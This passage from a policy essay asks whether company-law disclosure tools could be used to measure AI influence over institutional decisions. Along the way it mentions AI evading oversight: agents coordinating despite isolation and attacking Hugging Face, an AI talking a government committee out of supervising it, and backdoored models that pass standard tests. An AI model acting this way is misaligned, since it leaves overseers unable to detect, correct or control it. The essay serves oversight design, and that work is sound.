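Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a more personal shift in control in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations. They call a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. In their example, someone who values a forest that may be cleared for development, but is short of time, might ask an AI system to draft a public comment and send it without noticing that it supports the clearing.

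Because a conversation rarely shows what a person did afterwards, Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. The most common severe form, a risk of distorted beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the whole sample. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of people who sent in ratings may also have changed.

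This differs from counting delegated decisions, because Sharma and colleagues do not treat deference as harmful in itself. A saver who knowingly lets an AI system pick an index fund has delegated the decision, but is not disempowered if the fund suits what the saver wants. For institutions, the study's most useful finding is that users gave approving ratings more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to conversations in general. If officials react the same way, a regulator that surveys them on whether they are happy with their AI adviser would learn little about whether they still think for themselves.

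### What laws already require

Governments publish lists of some of their AI systems. Most US federal agencies must release a yearly inventory of their AI uses, with exceptions for defense and intelligence. Guidance from the White House budget office in 2025 adds safeguards where an AI output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard has central government departments describe how a tool fits into a decision and what people check. These registers count systems, so a program that sorts incoming mail and one that assesses benefit claims may each get one line. An entry can describe human oversight in detail without giving the number of times officials have overruled the system.

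The EU AI Act goes further for uses that it classes as high-risk, which include many in hiring, credit and public benefits. Suppliers must register these systems in an EU database and design them so that the people in charge can override the output and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these duties, which were due to start in August 2026. The Act does not require anyone to report how often people override the output. It also exempts some systems in these areas if they do not materially influence the outcome of a decision, for instance because they only perform a preparatory task. That test resembles the definition of AI influence used here, but preparatory work, such as preparing a board's papers, can also sway the outcome.

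Laws on developers of the most advanced AI deal mainly with catastrophic risk. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a transparency report on each new model. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of the dangers from using their own models internally. New York's law requires developers to have safety protocols and report safety incidents. In the EU, companies that signed a code of practice for general-purpose AI have promised to share safety reports on their models with the European Commission's AI Office.

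Pistillo and colleagues conclude that these laws largely do not require specific information about how much of their research companies have handed to AI. The reports companies must already write would be a convenient place for this information, and lawmakers could clarify that risk assessments have to cover the subject. California's Government Operations Agency has recommended requiring companies to report automation levels. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would require safety frameworks nationally and provide for independent bodies to verify them.

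### Why a count can flag the wrong institution

If a law only required institutions to report how many decisions they delegate, regulators could focus on the wrong institution. Consider two hypothetical benefit agencies that each decide 1,000 claims a year, with an AI system proposing an answer to every claim. Agency A lets the system decide 60 percent of claims alone, and agency B lets it decide 5 percent. At both agencies, the remaining proposals go to staff for approval. Testers then slip 100 bad proposals, such as refusals of plainly valid claims, among those awaiting approval at each agency.

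| | Institution A | Institution B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the AI system decides alone | 600 | 50 |
| Claims that staff approve or reject | 400 | 950 |
| Planted bad proposals that staff reject | 40 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Real bad proposals that staff would stop, out of 100 spread evenly over all claims | 16 | 2 |

A count of delegated decisions would flag A, which delegates twelve times as large a share as B, and would probably pass B. But A's staff would stop about eight times as many bad proposals if both staffs did as well as in the test. Of 100 real bad proposals, 40 would reach A's staff, who would reject 16, while 95 would reach B's staff, who would reject about two. In general, the share of bad proposals that staff stop is (1 − *d*) × *r*, where *d* is the share of decisions that the system makes alone and *r* is the share of bad proposals reaching staff that they reject.

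B's count of 50 delegated decisions is also misleading, because the true number may be close to 1,000. B's staff let through 98 of 100 bad proposals, so they are probably rubber-stamping most of the 950 claims they sign, and those approvals are delegated decisions too.

At A, 84 of every 100 bad proposals would still take effect, which is hardly reassuring. How much this matters depends on which claims the system handles on its own. If it handles only changes of address and leaves disputed claims to people, the agency may be well run. The count and the planted proposals measure different things, and a regulator would need both to know how much a faulty AI system could do.

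The rejection rate can mislead too. If A's staff also rejected 40 of 100 sound proposals, they would be no better at telling good from bad than if they had rejected 40% at random. Testers therefore have to plant good proposals as well, or count how many real proposals the staff wrongly reject. They also need a group of staff who decide the same planted cases without seeing a proposal. If 10 of 100 decisions at B reach the bad answer without the proposal, and 98 of 100 reach it with the proposal, the AI system accounts for 88 of the mistakes.

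Chance is a much smaller problem than the choice of flaws. With 100 planted proposals, B's true rejection rate could plausibly be as high as 7 percent and A's as low as 30 percent, so the gap between them is real. But an agency that plants its own proposals can make them so obviously bad that even inattentive staff catch 90 of 100, and it would then look better than a rival with harder tests and better staff.

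## Whether corporate disclosure rules can be carried over to AI influence

An agency that writes its own tests can make sure that its staff pass them. Company law has dealt for decades with people who would rather not be measured, so it is a natural place to look for better rules. No published work seems to develop the comparison at length, and the argument for it has to be assembled from the two literatures. It has five premises:

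1. Control can move before operations change.
2. The move leaves a trace that somebody can measure.
3. The law can require an identifiable party to report it.
4. The report comes while others can still respond.
5. AI influence is like shareholder control in these respects.

If all five premises hold, a duty to report AI influence should do for an institution's customers or citizens roughly what Schedule 13D does for shareholders. The premises hold only approximately even for shares, since many filings are late or include little about the filer's plans. A rule for AI could still be worth having if it had the same faults.

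### Control that moves quietly

When the pump company's buyer reaches 30 percent, it has votes that a court will enforce, whereas an AI system that advises the board has no such rights and the directors can stop consulting it at any time. This difference could suggest that no control has moved. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly notes that people who delegate may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

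But those options can decay. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes the payments company Klarna, which reported in 2024 that AI assistants were handling two thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna cut its workforce, later admitted it had gone too far and began hiring again. The paper also cites a study in which doctors who used AI continuously came to detect fewer precancerous growths, which suggests they were losing the skill. Klarna recovered because it could hire customer service staff, but a benefits agency that had lost the last people who understood its rules might need years to recover.

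The premise that control can shift unnoticed holds in a weaker form. Directors or officials keep legal control, but their practical ability to use it declines. Unlike in a creeping acquisition, operations may change at once because claims get decided faster and more cheaply, but few people investigate an improvement.

### A trace that somebody has to create

Share purchases create records even when regulators don't ask for them. Identifying AI influence requires knowing what an institution would have decided if its AI systems had advised differently, which nobody routinely records.

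An institution can record how much an AI system influences its decisions. Suppose a bank that consults a system on every loan has its officers write down their own answers before they see the system's. In a sample of 200 loans, the two answers differ on 80, and the officers switch to the system's answer on 60 of those. The system has changed 30 percent of all the decisions, but the officers gave way in 75 percent of the disagreements. The 75 percent is the better guide to what a faulty system could do, because the 30 percent also depends on how often the two answers differ.

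Officers who know that they can change their first answer may not think hard about it, and loans that the system decides alone have no first answer. Collecting first answers also takes time that the bank installed the system to save. The premise therefore holds for AI only if somebody makes institutions measure its influence. Votes leave a better but still imperfect record, because a count of shares missed Schaeffler's swaps and would also miss the influence of a consultant whose advice a board always follows.

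### Who would have to report

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household in 2030 that lets an AI agent speed up its internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI comes to the house because the new setup has been using a defense contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which one approved the change or how many agents there were.

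A buyer of shares has a name, an address and usually a plan, but an AI system may have none of these. Arbel and colleagues distinguish two resulting problems. "Thin" identification means tying each action to a responsible person, much as banks must know who their customers are. "Thick" identification means telling AI agents apart as lasting actors with their own goals, which the law would need to do to penalize the agents themselves.

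Schedule 13D requires whoever has power over the shares to report, and a rule on AI could place that duty on the institution that delegates decisions to it. But that institution is less like the buyer in a takeover than like the target, which benefits from the warning the buyer's report gives. Its officials would have to report how far they had stopped deciding for themselves, which they may not notice and would be reluctant to admit. The closest corporate precedent is therefore the British register of people with significant control, for which a company must investigate who influences it.

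Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation, which AI systems would run and identifiable people would own. It could make a contract or spend money only with a secure digital certificate, so each official act could be traced to an owner. This would help where AI agents do business on their own account, but it would do little about a board that follows AI advice, because the directors sign those decisions themselves.

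Sometimes a person with a purpose would be behind the AI's influence. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a scenario written with the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a chief executive who secretly trains the company's AI systems to serve his or her own interests. The group's members put the chance of a chief executive becoming dictator in this general way at 2 to 20 percent, assuming that AI systems don't take over themselves. These are guesses, and the scenario needs several things to go wrong at once. But it shows why any purpose statement would be hard to check, since a chief executive using loyal AI would look almost the same from outside as an AI system exploiting a chief executive.

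### Time to respond

A buyer who purchases 0.1 percent of the pump company a day adds about half a percent during the five-day filing window. AI influence can grow much faster. The share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude led rose by about four percentage points a month between February and August 2026. Suppose a company published such a figure 45 days after each quarter ended, the deadline for large American investment managers to report their holdings. Just before each new report, the latest figure would be four and a half months old and could be about 19 points too low.

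More frequent reporting could address the problem of speed. The harder problem is that the people who receive the reports may depend on the same AI. If a shareholder refuses to say who has an interest in the shares, a British court can suspend the shareholder's votes without the shareholder's help. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, warn that governments could come to depend on advanced AI for critical operations and take advice from systems that developers keep for internal use. Kulveit and colleagues add that any human review of an AI-run bureaucracy may itself need more AI.

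Outside investigators already face this. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts and six days at OpenAI's offices, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. They also used free credits for running AI models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate. In the scenario about the chief executive, a government committee takes over supervision of the company only after the secret training, and the AI system talks its members out of seeking more authority. Rival companies then check the system with weaker AI of their own and find nothing.

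This doesn't defeat the premise, but it means reports have to start while regulators can still check them without relying on the system they are checking. A regulator could keep staff who decide a sample of cases by hand, or use another developer's AI, though that AI would help less if the two systems make similar mistakes.

The law could also require notice before a decision is delegated. The usual argument for giving share buyers a few days of secrecy is that activist investors need the time to earn back their research costs. That argument doesn't apply to an institution that delegates, because it has nothing to buy in the meantime. It may have trade secrets, but Pistillo and colleagues suggest that AI companies could report to the government in confidence. Two bills before the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would let cabinet secretaries use emergency powers over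 AI. Pistillo and colleagues argue that officials cannot use such powers well if they can't see how much of its work a company has handed over to AI.

### Votes add up to 100 percent, but influence does not

Suppose a bank approves a loan only if both its officer and its AI system approve it, and each approves 800 of 1,000 applications. Changing the system's answer would change the result on the 800 loans that the officer approved, so the system has influence over 80 percent of the decisions. The officer also has influence over 80 percent by the same reasoning, and the two figures add up to 160 percent. Suppose instead that the bank follows the majority of three AI systems that always give the same answer. Changing any one system's answer would not change the result, so each has no influence by itself, although together they determine every decision.

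Voting power is not proportional to votes held. A shareholder with 49.9 percent of the votes has no power over an election if one rival holds the rest. Company law deals with this by counting votes, which have a fixed total, and treating the count as evidence of control. AI influence has no fixed total, so there is no threshold at which control must have passed from people to machines, as it must when a buyer reaches 51 percent of the votes.

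People can also lose control without anybody gaining it. Chin and colleagues define control more broadly than company law does, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they argue that AI could take this away through disruption alone. The pump company's buyer gains the power that other shareholders lose, but an institution whose staff no longer understand its AI systems may have nobody in charge. There would then be no controller to name on a disclosure form.

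The reverse can happen too. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) considers AI systems that vote for small investors according to their preferences. Because few small investors vote now, this could increase their influence. Suppose the pump company's buyer has 20 million shares, institutions vote all of their 40 million, and small investors own the other 40 million but vote only 10 million. The buyer needs just over 30 percent of the others' votes to win a majority. If AI representatives cast 30 million votes for the small investors instead, the buyer needs nearly 36 percent. The number of votes cast by AI would rise from zero to 30 million, yet small shareholders would be better represented, provided that the systems followed their preferences. If all the systems ran on one biased model, that model would in effect control 30 million votes, more than the buyer's 20 million.

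### Selling for a price and delegating for convenience

Shareholders who sell to a secret buyer receive money, so the SEC could at least try to estimate what secrecy costs them. Institutions delegate to AI because it is faster or cheaper, or because their competitors have done so. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind those that give it up. Nobody pays institutions for the control they give up, so there is no price that regulators could call unfair.

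The people affected by delegation to AI are often not the ones who decide on it. If a benefits agency hands its decisions to an AI system, claimants cannot leave as shareholders can by selling their shares, and most cannot vote out the agency's managers. Disclosure would help them only if a legislature, a court or a newspaper acted on it. The comparison with shareholders is closer for customers of a company that has competitors, since they can leave.

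Another difference is that an institution can easily change what it reports. Suppose a law required insurers to report when an AI system decided at least half of their claims alone. An insurer whose system decided 600 of 1,000 claims could avoid reporting by having an employee click "approve" on 101 of them. At ten seconds each, this would take about 17 minutes and change none of the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues predict that the more value is lost by limiting AI, the harder companies will try to get around the limits.

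Share buyers also avoid reporting, by stopping at 4.9 percent or using swaps. But they cannot turn a 6 percent stake into 4 percent by describing it differently, and other people have reasons to catch them. Brokers and banks keep their own records, and a target company may sue, as CSX did. With AI, the institution and its supplier both benefit from more delegation, so neither is likely to expose the other. A regulator could still make them report separately and compare the figures. If the supplier's records showed that an insurer's staff approved each of 1,000 recommendations within a few seconds of opening it, the insurer would have trouble presenting those approvals as human decisions.

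### Many copies of one model

Suppose five banks each wrongly refuse one sound applicant in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all five refuse the same sound applicant is one in 100,000. If all five use the same AI model in the same way, and it always misjudges the same kind of person, the chance is one in ten. Each bank's report would look the same in both cases, because the danger comes from what the banks have in common, and no bank can see that in its own figures.

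Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supplied 88 percent of the language models that businesses used through direct software connections in 2025. They warn that a failure at one supplier could spread to many companies at once.

Takeover law treats separate holders as a group only if they share a purpose, so ten funds that merely run the same voting software fall outside the rule. The White House's *Executive Order 14366* (2025) raised the question of whether a proxy adviser's clients might count as a group. According to the order, two firms have more than 90 percent of the market for proxy advice. Advisers already fall outside the federal proxy rules, including those against fraud, because they only advise. As Freshfields explains, a federal appeals court held that the SEC had not shown that the firms "solicited" proxies, which the rules require. An AI supplier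 doesn't ask its customers to decide anything in particular either, so a rule that depended on persuasion or agreement would miss it.

Copies can also agree with one another. METR found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had coordinated through a message board, though they were supposed to be isolated from one another. But a rule that required proof of agreement would not cover the five banks, whose copies never communicate.

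It is better to start by asking, as with the funds' voting software, who can change how the model behaves. Chin and colleagues give an example from early 2026, when the AI director of the chip company AMD complained publicly that an update to Claude had made it use 80 times as many requests to produce worse work for the same human effort. AMD's engineers had not chosen the change. A supplier that can alter decisions at thousands of institutions with one update could reasonably be required to report the total.

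This would not work for models that anyone can download, because nobody can change all the copies. If every institution had to name the model behind each important type of decision, regulators could add up each model's influence across institutions themselves, without having to prove that anyone had formed a group.

The sum would overstate the problem, since two banks can give the same model different instructions and data, and their staff may check its work with different care. Testers could measure how much the institutions' mistakes overlap by giving them all the same planted bad proposals. Suppose two agencies using the same model each accept 20 out of 100. About four would get past both agencies if their mistakes were unrelated, and all 20 would if their mistakes were identical. Some overlap would occur even without a shared model, because some bad proposals are harder to spot than others,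 so the testers should also compare agencies that use different models.

If the overlap is large, the remedy is variety. On 3 December 2026, SEC chair Paul Atkins similarly urged investment managers to rely less on any single source of voting advice, EconoTimes reports.

### Which corporate tools carry over

| Corporate tool | Use in company law | Use for AI influence |
|---|---|---|
| Graded tests | Weigh the size of a stake with other ties | Weigh the share of decisions delegated with the quality of review |
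| Purpose statements | Make a buyer disclose its plans | Make the institution and the supplier disclose theirs |
| Aggregation | Adds up the holdings of a group | Adds up decisions that depend on one model |
| Reserved decisions | Keep some powers with the board | Keep some decisions with people |
| Thresholds | Require a report at a fixed stake | Would depend on the stakes of the decision and on test results |
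| Filing windows | Allow some days after the purchase | Would require notice before a major change |
| Mandatory bids | Let other shareholders sell at a fair price | None |

Graded tests carry over best. The Federal Reserve allows an investor fewer ties to a bank as the investor's stake grows. A regulator could likewise let an agency delegate more decisions to an AI system if its staff review the rest well. Staff can stop only the bad proposals that reach them. If the regulator wanted at least half of all bad proposals stopped, an agency whose staff rejected 90 percent of planted bad proposals could let its system decide up to 44 percent of cases without review. At 70 percent the limit would be 29 percent, and an agency whose staff caught only half could delegate nothing. This assumes that bad proposals are spread evenly over all cases, so an agency that delegated only its simplest cases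 should be allowed to delegate more.

Purpose statements carry over too, but institutions and suppliers would have to make them, because nobody could rely on an AI system to do so. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that developers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Institutions can say which decisions they intend to delegate to AI next. Suppliers can say whether they have trained a system to favor anyone, and the law could punish a false answer. A chief executive planning a coup would lie, but employees who knew of the training would then have a specific false statement to report.

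Company law already recognizes reserved decisions. The Delaware court struck down the bylaw on removing officers to protect the board's power to choose them, and foreign-investment reviewers look at who can close a factory or appoint senior managers. The list of reserved decisions that Pistillo and colleagues want from AI companies would serve a similar purpose, but it could easily become a formality. Without planted proposals to test the signers, the public would learn who signs each decision but not whether that person thinks about it.

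Disclosure thresholds need more changes to work for AI influence. Kulveit and colleagues treat the point at which human influence becomes critically weak as an open research question, and because influence has no fixed total, that point can't simply be calculated. Congress faced a milder version of this problem in 1970, when it lowered the disclosure threshold to 5 percent mainly because buyers were stopping just short of 10. Legislators could likewise set initial thresholds and adjust them once they saw how institutions behaved. They could start with a low threshold for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as refusing someone's benefits, and a high one or none for changes of address.

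Advance notice would mostly replace filing windows, as described above. The exception is what Pistillo and colleagues call a "window of temporary, unintentional" delegation, the time between an agent's harmful action and a person's fix. Nobody can give advance notice of unintentional delegation, and a deadline of a few days would be far too slow for agents that act within minutes. The useful rule in that case is a limit on how long the agents may keep running.

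Mandatory bids do not carry over to AI influence, because they depend on a shareholder owning something with a price and being able to leave by selling it. The closest equivalent is a right to have a person decide one's case, since it also offers individuals a way out. But it would return only one decision at a time to human control, and it would achieve nothing if the person simply approved whatever the system proposed.

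### When more AI influence does no harm

Some people doubt that growing AI influence is a problem. The landed aristocracy lost much of its relative power during the industrial revolution, yet most people ended up better off, and many aristocrats did not become poorer. Retired people live comfortably on savings and pensions without doing the work that produces their income. On this view, people could prosper beside AI systems that make most decisions, as long as the law protected their property and rights.

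Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's warning that the aristocracy owned most of the capital and still lost power when the economy changed quickly. Their broader answer is that the law protects people partly because states need them. States that live on oil revenue tend to answer less to their citizens because they need less from them. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, governments everywhere might have less reason to protect pensioners. The optimists could be right for decades before this mattered, but a disclosure rule doesn't require anyone to settle the question, just as Schedule 13D applies equally to buyers who will improve a company and buyers who will loot it.

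However, a rule that treated every report as an alarm would do damage. Suppose 10,000 institutions use AI to make decisions and 100 of them have lost the ability to correct it. If a test flags 90 of those 100 but also 5 percent of the other 9,900, it flags 585 institutions, and 495 of them, about 85 percent, are false alarms. If one of those 495 responded by dropping a system that erred in 3 percent of cases and going back to staff who erred in 8 percent, it would make 50 more mistakes in every 1,000 decisions.

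Overreacting to a fault can also do more harm than the fault itself. Chin and colleagues imagine a government that relies on AI to watch its border with a hostile neighbor and finds that the system makes too many errors. Feeling that it has lost control, the government sends combat troops while engineers repair the software, although the repairs alone would have solved the problem. The neighbor takes the deployment as preparation for an attack, which could lead to a war that cannot be undone.

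False alarms rarely cause trouble in ownership disclosure, because a filing triggers nothing automatically. The market mostly ignores the many filings that only reflect corporate actions. A first report on AI influence could likewise lead only to a second, harder test by outsiders. If the first report flagged 90 failing institutions and 495 sound ones, and the second test flagged all 90 but only 5 percent of the 495, about 25 false alarms would remain. But the sound institutions might fail both tests for the same reason, for instance because their decisions are unusually hard to judge, and then far more would remain. Before ordering anyone to switch off an AI system, a regulator would still have to look at what the institution does with it.
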